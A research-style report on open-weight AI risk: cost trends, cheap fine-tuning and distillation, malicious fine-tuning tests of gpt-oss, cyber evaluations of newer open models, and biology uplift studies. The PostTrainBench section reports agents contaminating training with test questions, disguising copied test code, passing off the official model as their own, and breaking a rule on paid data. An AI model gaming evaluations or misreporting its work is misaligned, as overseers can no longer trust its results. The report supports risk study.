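Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a faster decline. They measured the price of completing a whole benchmark, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it writes a lot of them. Between April 2024 and October 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To estimate how much of this came from better methods, they looked only at open models, where competition between hosts keeps profit margins low, and divided out the falling price of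 chips. This left a decline of about threefold a year.

The rate of decline varied widely. The price of reaching the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. But the cost of running the benchmarks on current models stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. An individual can therefore expect the abilities of models from a year or two ago to become very cheap, while the best available model costs about as much to use as its predecessors did.

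### How small a harmful model can be

A small model may be enough for some kinds of harm. Puri's RAND study found that ten old data-centre chips could produce the material for several kinds of fraud and disinformation. It also measured how fast the model size needed to reach a given score is falling. Puri used results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The leaderboard averages six tests of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. Among the models that beat a given average, he took the size at the 25th percentile, so that one unusually small model could not set the trend. For an average of 35 percent, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

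Puri published the study in January 2026, but the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the year in question is probably 2024. He acknowledges that developers may have tuned many of these models to the tests.

Applying the rate to Kimi K3 shows how uncertain it is. K3 is 70 times too large for a gaming card that holds 40 billion parameters. At tenfold a year, shrinking it enough would take:

log₁₀(70) ≈ 1.8 years

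That would be the spring of 2028. But if K3 was five months behind the frontier in July 2026, and models that run on gaming cards are 6 to 12 months behind, a gaming card should be able to run a model as capable as K3 by February 2027 at the latest. The two estimates may differ because K3 is larger than a model of its ability has to be. Another possible explanation is that small models do better on benchmarks than they would in practice, in which case the estimate based on Epoch's lag is too early.

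Puri based the scale of the simulated campaigns on real events. The disinformation campaign copied a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. The email fraud followed a 2015 case in which Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment, lost more than $46 million. Other simulations covered fabricated sexual images and a cloned voice that could hold a conversation. Puri raised his upper estimates tenfold because an attacker might also need to research victims or use a reasoning model.

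The amounts of text are small by the standards of 2026. For the disinformation campaign, Puri varied the number of posts from 50,000 to 100,000, their length from 50 to 100 tokens, and the model from 2 billion to 30 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, the smallest version takes 10¹⁶ operations and the largest 6 × 10¹⁷. A chip that sustained 10¹³ operations a second would finish the smallest in 17 minutes and the largest in 17 hours, while the real campaign lasted two weeks. At Mozilla's price of $0.40 per million tokens, the largest version would cost $4.

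But producing the material is only part of a campaign. In the Ubiquiti simulation, Puri assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts that send the messages. Getting into those accounts may be the hardest part of the fraud. A disinformation campaign needs thousands of accounts that the platform doesn't delete, and readers who believe what they see. It is doubtful whether the original Brexit accounts changed anyone's vote.

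Puri does cite some evidence that the material is good enough. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages that persuaded readers, and that many larger models did no better. In other experiments, people recognised fake faces and synthetic voices only about 60 percent of the time. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 could write fraudulent emails as effective as those of human experts. Puri points out that small open models have since passed Claude 3.5 on a leaderboard of user preferences, but those users were not judging fraudulent emails.

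### Why lower compute thresholds would miss

Many AI rules use compute as a measure of danger, including the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and American export restrictions on powerful chips. Puri argues that neither does much about small models, and that stricter limits would mainly hurt other people.

The European threshold is already too high to cover many strong open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. The small gpt-oss-20B took 5.5 × 10²³, so regulators would have to lower the threshold about 18-fold to include it. The lower threshold would also cover Llama 2-70B from 2023 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2024, which are weak by current standards.

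The alternative is to restrict the compute used to run models. Puri claims that ordinary jobs need more of this compute than the harmful campaigns do, but his figures only partly support that. He gives 10 to 100 trillion operations for a day of transcribing calls at a 20-seat call centre, while the disinformation campaign needs at least 10,000 trillion by the calculation above. Screening a large company's email for fraud also takes less than the campaign.

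His conclusion holds for the heavier jobs. Training a system that recommends products or advertisements takes 1 million trillion to 10 million trillion operations, more than even the largest version of the disinformation campaign. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 100,000 trillion to 1 million trillion, about as much as the larger versions. A limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop a good deal of research and business, while someone spreading disinformation could get around it by using a smaller model or taking a few more days. Some proposals go further and would limit the chips that private individuals may own.

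Puri recommends testing what models can do instead of counting compute, and making institutions harder to attack. But a developer can train a model to do badly on the official tests, and many organisations lack the money and staff to defend themselves.

### Using the lag to prepare

If open models eventually gain most of the abilities of closed ones, the lag is also a warning period. Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, calls it an "adaptation buffer". The idea is that trying to stop an ability from ever spreading is likely to fail, so society should use the time before it spreads to become more resilient.

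The clearest attempt so far to give defenders a head start began in April 2026, when Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws by itself and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within about five months, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open model that could also build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in making its caution look worthwhile, but the defenders did get a head start.

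A head start is only useful if somebody notices the new ability early. Mythos Preview's developer tested the model for dangerous skills and announced the results. If a company misses an ability or keeps quiet about it, much of the head start can be lost before anyone outside starts to prepare. There would be no head start if an open model reached a dangerous ability first, or if someone stole and published a closed model's weights. Attackers who get past a closed model's safeguards don't have to wait for an open one.

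The buffer also has to be long enough, and in computer security it may be shrinking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in 70 security tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require longer planning, the lag was about seven months, though the institute considers this weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

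Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until a developer fixes it and users install the fix. Hospitals and factories can take much longer than four months to update their equipment. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on versions that did not yet have them, for about $1,000 each.

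The argument is weakest where no good defence exists. A company can repair software in days if it has to, but a six-month lag would not leave enough time to develop a vaccine and distribute it to a whole population. Puri notes that designing and releasing a biological weapon may be much easier than that.

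## Improving an open model on a small budget: s1 and its successors

A person who downloads an open model can also train it further. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford University and three other institutions showed how little this could cost. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how they turned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot from Alibaba, into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The training used 1,000 examples and took 26 minutes. OpenAI had not published the method behind its first reasoning model, o1-preview.

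### A thousand worked solutions

The researchers first collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematics problems from websites. The rest included questions from science olympiads and law school admission tests. They sent every question to Gemini Flash Thinking, a stronger model from Google, and saved its reasoning and answer.

They then discarded most of this material. Removing errors and badly formatted questions left 51,581. Next they tried the questions on two Qwen models, including the one they meant to train, and dropped any that either model could solve, which left 24,496. From these they chose the final 1,000, spread over 50 subjects, favoring questions that had taken Gemini a long time to work through.

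Fine-tuning on the 1,000 solutions took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that comes to about $21, less than a third of the cost of nanochat's January 2026 run.

The $21 does not cover most of the work. The researchers also had to generate 59,000 solutions, grade them with another model and run comparisons, one of which used 394 chip-hours and cost about $1,180. But they published the examples and the code, so anyone who repeats the training can skip these steps.

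The finished model, s1-32B, also relies on a technique applied while it runs. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the program running it removes the stop signal and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often finds a mistake in its reasoning. This raised its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, from 50 to 56.7 percent, or two more problems out of 30. The benefit levelled off after about six repetitions, and too many could make the model repeat itself.

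The table gives the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues reported for s1-32B and the models they compared it with. Sky-T1, Bespoke-32B and R1-Distill are other open models of about the same size that learned from a stronger model's solutions.

| Model | Training examples for reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none reported | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
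| s1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | undisclosed | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

Epoch AI lists the original Qwen model at 47% on GPQA-Diamond, so the gain was between 11 and 13 percentage points, or 21 to 25 more correct answers out of 198. s1-32B scored higher than o1-preview in competition mathematics but well below it in science.

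### Why so little training was enough

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen could already reason, because its original training on trillions of tokens had included a lot of reasoning. On this view, the thousand examples only got the model to use that ability.

In s1, training on all 59,000 examples gave no clear improvement over training on the chosen 1,000, and an AI grader judged only 53.6 percent of those 1,000 solutions correct. A model could not learn much mathematics from solutions that are nearly half wrong, but it can still pick up the habit of working at length and checking its steps.

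The size of the base model also matters a great deal. DeepSeek used solutions from its R1 model to train Qwen models of several sizes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.1 percent on GPQA-Diamond, the 7-billion version 49.1 percent and the 1.5-billion version 33.8 percent.

Other results suggest that the examples did more than bring out an ability the model already had. When the researchers let the original Qwen model try each problem up to 64 times and took its most common answer, it still couldn't match s1-32B. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples also produced a much higher AIME score than s1's thousand, though the science score was only 2.5 points higher. A thousand examples seem to provide most of the available gain in science and perhaps two-thirds of it in competition mathematics.

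Choosing the examples took some skill. A model trained on a random 1,000 examples from the same collection scored 36.7 percent on AIME, compared with 50 percent for the model trained on the selected set, when both ran without the "Wait" trick. The gap is only four problems, but the model trained on random examples did worse on the other tests too.

The group soon released a second version, s1.1, which replaced Gemini's solutions with ones from DeepSeek-R1, according to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Epoch AI lists s1.1 at 63.6 percent on GPQA-Diamond, four points above the original. That difference is eight questions and could be luck. Even if it was, the switch had a practical benefit, because R1 is an open-weight model that a builder can use as the teacher without a closed company's permission.

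### What the training did not improve

All three tests in the table have short answers that a program can mark. The tests don't measure whether a model can run a long project, use software or notice that a plan is failing. Those abilities matter more for a capable agent than skill at competition mathematics.

Longer thinking also does little for a model that lacks the facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that extra thinking was not an effective way to improve answers that depend on knowledge across 14 reasoning models, some of which were made to continue with up to twelve repetitions of "Wait". This limits what an s1-style project can do for someone who needs specialised information that the base model never learned.

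Companies soon got similar science scores with much smaller models. In Epoch AI's data, LG's EXAONE-Deep reached 62.6 percent on GPQA-Diamond with 7.8 billion parameters in March 2025, and a Tencent model reached 61.1 percent with about 4 billion in August. Both are free to download, so within seven months a home user who wanted s1's level of ability in science no longer needed to repeat the training.

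### Letting an agent do the training

Experienced researchers designed s1, so whether a beginner could improve a model without them depends partly on how well an AI agent can replace them. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly. It gave commercial agents a small base model, a test to aim for, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours, but no training data, starter code or advice.

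Rank and colleagues paired four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with seven tests, for 28 combinations. The agents could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another AI model looked for violations, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score. For comparison, Rank and colleagues used the official versions of the same four models, which the companies' own engineers had post-trained.

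The overall score is an average in which each test's weight is inversely proportional to how much the official post-training raised the score on that test. That training added less than 30 points on AIME and on GPQA, but more than 80 on function calling, which means writing a correctly formatted command for another program. AIME and GPQA therefore each count about three times as much as function calling.

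In one documented run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a Gemma model to write short Python functions. Its first attempt used 203,000 examples and ran out of time after almost six hours. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and tried again. It finished after nine hours and 20 minutes, and the Gemma model's score rose from zero to 37.3 percent. Claude cost $4.62 and the chip about $28.

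The best agent in the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the official models. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), by researchers at Chinese universities and Alibaba, describes a system of several agents that scored 39 percent under the same limits.

| Test | Untrained | Claude Opus 4.6, March | TrainExplorer, November | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
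| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
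| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The untrained models scored 7.5 percent. In March, the best agent achieved 36 percent of the engineers' improvement over that baseline, and TrainExplorer achieved 72 percent. The comparison did not include Anthropic's Fable models, which are stronger than the Claude models it tested, so the gap between agents and engineers may be even smaller.

The early gains were easy. The untrained models scored 8.5 percent on GPQA, where random guessing would score about 25 percent, because they often failed to answer in the required format. Showing them a few sample answers, without training, raised their overall average to 18.1 percent. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach about 30 percent by teaching the models to follow instructions, and that going further would take harder methods, such as distillation from a stronger model.

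The comparison also favours the agents, because each agent-trained model had to do well on only one test, while each official model had to handle all seven and much else. That explains how an agent in March could train a Gemma model in ten hours to score 89 percent on function calling, when Google's own version, a general assistant, scored 67.

### What still takes expertise

Most agents in the March study started with ordinary fine-tuning and stuck with it, adjusting the data and settings. Few tried reinforcement learning. Many stopped long before the ten hours were up, and Qwen3 Max often quit without producing a working model.

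TrainExplorer addresses the first of these problems with a library of more than 300 research papers, from which one agent picks methods to try. It also changes only one part of the training at a time, so that it can identify what caused an improvement. When both systems used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer scored 39.0 percent and a standard coding agent scored 31.7 percent. In a separate trial on the smallest base model, the score was 37.8 percent with both features, 32.5 percent without the library and 34.2 percent without the one-change rule. Software can now give a beginner some of the benefit of two ordinary research habits, reading the literature and running controlled experiments.

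Cheating is harder for a beginner to deal with. In one group of runs, Rank and colleagues counted 23 cases where agents contaminated their training with test material. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions copied from the test but left the rest unchanged. After several failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model as its own work. Another agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with a paid service, then did so some hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in its working record.

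A person who can't read the training code might accept such a model as a success and only later find out that it had memorised the test. The agents also had an existing test to optimise for. Someone who wants a model to have an ability that nobody has measured must first work out how to measure it, which takes knowledge of the subject. The need for expertise in running the training is quickly becoming less of a constraint, but knowing what to train for and whether the model has really learned it still matters.

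### Free text and checkable problems

Someone who starts from an open model has little need to collect general text, because the developer has already trained the model on it. Epoch AI found that the amount of training text per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

Example sets for fine-tuning are also easy to find in popular subjects. The PostTrainBench agents found free sets for programming and function calling on their own. In less popular subjects, a builder may have to write the examples. The maker of *Brie Llama 3B*, a small model that imitates philosophical prose, wrote 1,213 by hand, then trained the model in about 36 minutes on one rented chip. It is realistic to teach a model a style with so little data, but a person can't write examples of a skill they don't have.

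Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to mark the model's attempts, which can be hard to build. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. In programming, someone has to write tests that wrong solutions fail. For an agent that works in a company's software, the builder needs a copy of that software that can be reset for each of thousands of attempts. If the marking has gaps, the model can learn to exploit them instead of doing the task.

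Good problems accumulate slowly. AIME 2024 had only 30 questions, and the s1 group added 205 in two new collections, one from Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics and one from interviews for trading jobs. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects open models to stay close to closed ones mainly in coding, where public code is abundant and programs can check the answers.

Even companies look for help with this work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Alibaba used it to help build reinforcement learning environments. An individual can ask a model to do the same, but still has to pay for the computing and check that the tasks make sense.

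### Distillation by one person and by a company

Anthropic also reports that operators linked to Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train Alibaba's Qwen models. That is about 2,600 times the 59,000 solutions the s1 group generated, and about 151,000 times the 1,000 it used. At its peak, the operation gathered nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, a rate that would match the s1 group's 59,000 in about half an hour.

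A single account working at the average rate of those 3,500 would make about 860 exchanges a day:

59,029 ÷ 860 ≈ 69 days

151,000,000 ÷ 860 ≈ 176,000 days, or about 480 years

Money gives a similar answer. If each exchange cost one cent, the s1 pool would cost $590 and Alibaba's collection $1.5 million.

These numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and they count exchanges with Claude, not examples used in training. Anthropic also attributes smaller collections to Moonshot, with over 23 million exchanges in the same three months, and to Xiaomi, with over 400,000 in 20 days. Fast Company Middle East mentions someone who allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times, which one determined person could manage.

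An individual doesn't need Alibaba's volume of data to get a useful result. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would add up to the same amount if they averaged 5,000 tokens each. The s1 group needed 394 chip-hours to train on 59,000 examples. At the same rate, 800,000 would take about 5,300 chip-hours, or $16,000, which is expensive for one person but not impossible. The result would be a model much like R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek already offers for free.

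Companies with closed models are making distillation harder. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Anthropic can ask suspicious customers to prove their identity. The company reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the computer security skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to models with weaker protection. A lone builder can avoid these obstacles by distilling an open model, but can expect to stay behind the closed models.

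Distillation also passes on ability without the safeguards. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a distilled model can become more useful for dangerous work in biology or computer security even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. If that is right, a company can't prevent the transfer just by training its model to refuse dangerous questions.

### Whether distillation and talent can close the gap

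Anson Ho, an analyst at Epoch AI, has examined whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can catch up through copying, distillation and better ideas. He doubts that all three together are enough.

Talented researchers can save a lot of compute, but the richest companies employ many of them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Testing new ideas also requires large experiments, which favour whoever has more chips.

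Copying a system takes fewer resources than inventing one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But the leaders can also copy their followers, and a follower that learned a secret on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model.

Ho finds distillation the most promising of the three. He estimates that it could cut the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin, because the savings differ greatly between benchmarks and some distilled models do well on tests but recall fewer facts. Distillation also works less well as the student model gets smaller, and it does not remove the need for reinforcement learning.

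Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about followers, arguing that rivals eventually work out every advance and that distillation speeds them up. Both views can be true, since a follower can reproduce each advance a few months late without ever taking the lead.

OpenAI's research computing bill for 2024 was 500,000 times an individual's budget of $10,000, so even a tenfold saving would leave a 50,000-fold gap. An individual's model stays within a year or so of the frontier because it builds on work that companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have already paid for and released.

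Ho makes an exception for narrow abilities, where distillation can save much more compute. On the mathematics test MATH, the models trained on R1's solutions matched ordinary models that had used at least hundreds of times more compute. A malicious builder may want only one skill, and OpenAI tested how much fine-tuning could improve gpt-oss at narrow skills of that kind.

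## OpenAI's test of what a malicious builder could make of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Before publishing a model, developers often test whether it refuses harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can change how it responds. So the researchers trained private versions of gpt-oss for harmful work in biology and computer security, and measured how capable those versions became (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

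OpenAI used the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 60 gigabytes, so a home user would need at least two top gaming cards to run the model.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the level OpenAI's safety policy calls High, and whether publishing the model would make open models as a group more dangerous. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat.

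For comparison, Wallace and colleagues tested o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

### What the harmful versions could do

The table shows how the version trained for biology did on OpenAI's four main tests, all of them written.

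| Biology test | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | Better | Worse | About the same |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | Close | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Worse | Better |

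The experts' scores varied a lot from test to test. They got only about 20 percent on the long answers, so beating them there is less impressive than it sounds. The model scored below the experts on the troubleshooting test, which is probably the best guide to laboratory work because scientists wrote it from procedures they had used themselves and that were not online.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the harmful version scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

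Training for computer security achieved very little. Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a prepared program to find a hidden piece of text. The trained version improved so little on the professional-level challenges that the gain could have been chance, and it still scored below o3. Every model, including o3, also failed on all five of the simulated computer networks the researchers built unless it had hints.

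The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned approaches that were working, problems that had little to do with security. Letting it try again helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while privately searching published code for flaws, but making them on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

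According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even with OpenAI's own training methods. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not advance it significantly, and OpenAI published the weights.

### A small step from a high level

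In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) finds the same results more troubling. Zhang points out that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on the practical knowledge test, and the best models came within five points of human experts. The version trained for harm beat o3 by a point on this test, so the 1.2-point gap probably refers to a different version.

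The two papers differ mainly on what to compare the model with. Wallace and colleagues put most weight on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. By that measure gpt-oss looks fairly harmless, because other open models were about as capable. Zhang is more concerned with how capable all these models had become and that nobody can withdraw them. Wallace and colleagues accept part of this argument, since even small additions could eventually bring open models to High.

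The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it looks, because in July 2025, a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If open models trail closed ones by six or seven months in biology, as they do on general tests, an open model would have reached that level in early 2026.

But the score that worries Zhang comes from a multiple-choice test. Compared with experts, the models did worse at working out why an experiment had failed, which is the kind of help a novice in a laboratory would need.

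### How close one person could get

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker far richer than an individual builder, one who knows how to train models, can collect specialist data and has at least $1 million for computing. At $3 per chip-hour, that buys about 333,000 chip-hours, compared with 3,300 for someone with $10,000. The researchers also had OpenAI's training software, and they note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the data they used. One person probably could not have made gpt-oss more dangerous than they did, so their results are a reasonable upper bound for August 2025.

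An individual might still have come close to OpenAI's result. Most of the improvement in biology came from the model's willingness to answer and its use of web search, and the specialist training seems to have added less. Özcan and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply. OpenAI's larger budget therefore gave it only a modest advantage over a much poorer attacker. Both were limited mainly by the original capabilities of gpt-oss.

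Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that the software around the model was simple, so the bound is not exact. Better software could improve performance with the same weights. The bound also doesn't apply to later models.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that most people still cannot run or fine-tune the largest open models because doing so takes too much computing power and expertise. It concludes that the main danger comes from well-resourced attackers. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and publishes such models, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

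The argument is stronger for training than for use, because one person could afford to rent enough machines to run Kimi K3 for a working day. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that once somebody has made a harmful version, others can copy it. One well-funded group could pay to make it, and everyone else would then pay only to run it.

### What newer open models can do

The computer security results went out of date within a year. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results:

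| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Average score on developing attacks on a browser |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 17 | 32.2% |
| Leading American models (closed) | 28.5 | 76.2% |

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. They did not have to remove any safeguards first, because K3 helped when asked. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 browser tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20.

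Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the following month. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once and refused none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a software flaw in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for the restricted Mythos model.

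These tests differ from the ones OpenAI used in 2025, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But even after OpenAI trained gpt-oss for the task, it could not get through any simulated network without hints. An individual can download K3 or GLM-5.3, which sometimes can, without any further training. Attackers' own records, such as the OALABS logs, are better evidence of what individuals achieve against real targets.

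In biology, part of the concern is that nobody can see how people use open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could help someone develop biological weapons, and that it banned and reported those accounts. If someone had asked an open model the same questions at home, no company would have noticed.

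Some developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot made their latest models less able to carry out cyberattacks, and that Alibaba did not publish the weights of its newest flagship. The Chinese government had just proposed restricting exports of AI tools that can attack important infrastructure.

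This may slow the spread of future abilities, but it can't affect models that people have already downloaded. It could also hurt defenders. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had wrongly flagged its work as an attack.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. If the knowledge is missing, removing the model's refusals will not reveal it, and an attacker has to find the data and train the model on it.

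OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the material from several biology collections. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the halving. The two did about equally well in biology, which suggests the halving made no substantial difference.

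That result is disappointing for anyone hoping to make a model safe by removing some of its training data. But it also suggests that an attacker would gain little by training gpt-oss on more general biology. Wallace and colleagues did not test restoring the hazardous documents, and they acknowledge that this might have helped more than their own training did.

More thorough filtering seems to work better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text that could help with biological threats. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on that subject and just as well on unrelated ones. They also resisted relearning the missing material, even after training on 300 million tokens of it. Earlier protections, which developers added after the main training, failed after less than a tenth as much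 training.

An individual could easily afford that much retraining:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A rented chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 35 hours, which would cost $70 at $2 an hour. Collecting 300 million tokens of specialist text is much harder, so in this case data would limit a person more than compute would.

However, O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for. Only the original developer can decide to filter.

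Filtering training data looks weaker as a safeguard in models that work directly with genetic sequences. Evo 2 predicts DNA much as a language model predicts text. Its developers filtered out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a test of whether further training could undo this filtering in the 7-billion-parameter version. In some cases the model quickly gained the missing ability, and even before the further training it contained some information relevant to the excluded viruses.

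Making a virus takes much more than predicting a sequence. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. The scientists had a laboratory and the training to use it, both of which an individual builder may lack.

### Novices in a laboratory

AI helps novices answer questions about biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with others who had only the internet, on tasks done entirely at a computer. AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, and the average score on a difficult virology test from 5.1 to 27.7 percent.

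In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation Active Site tested whether this help carries over to physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

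The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and each person had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

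The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Hong and colleagues had made a prediction, and so had a separate group of biology experts and skilled forecasters.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' prediction | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
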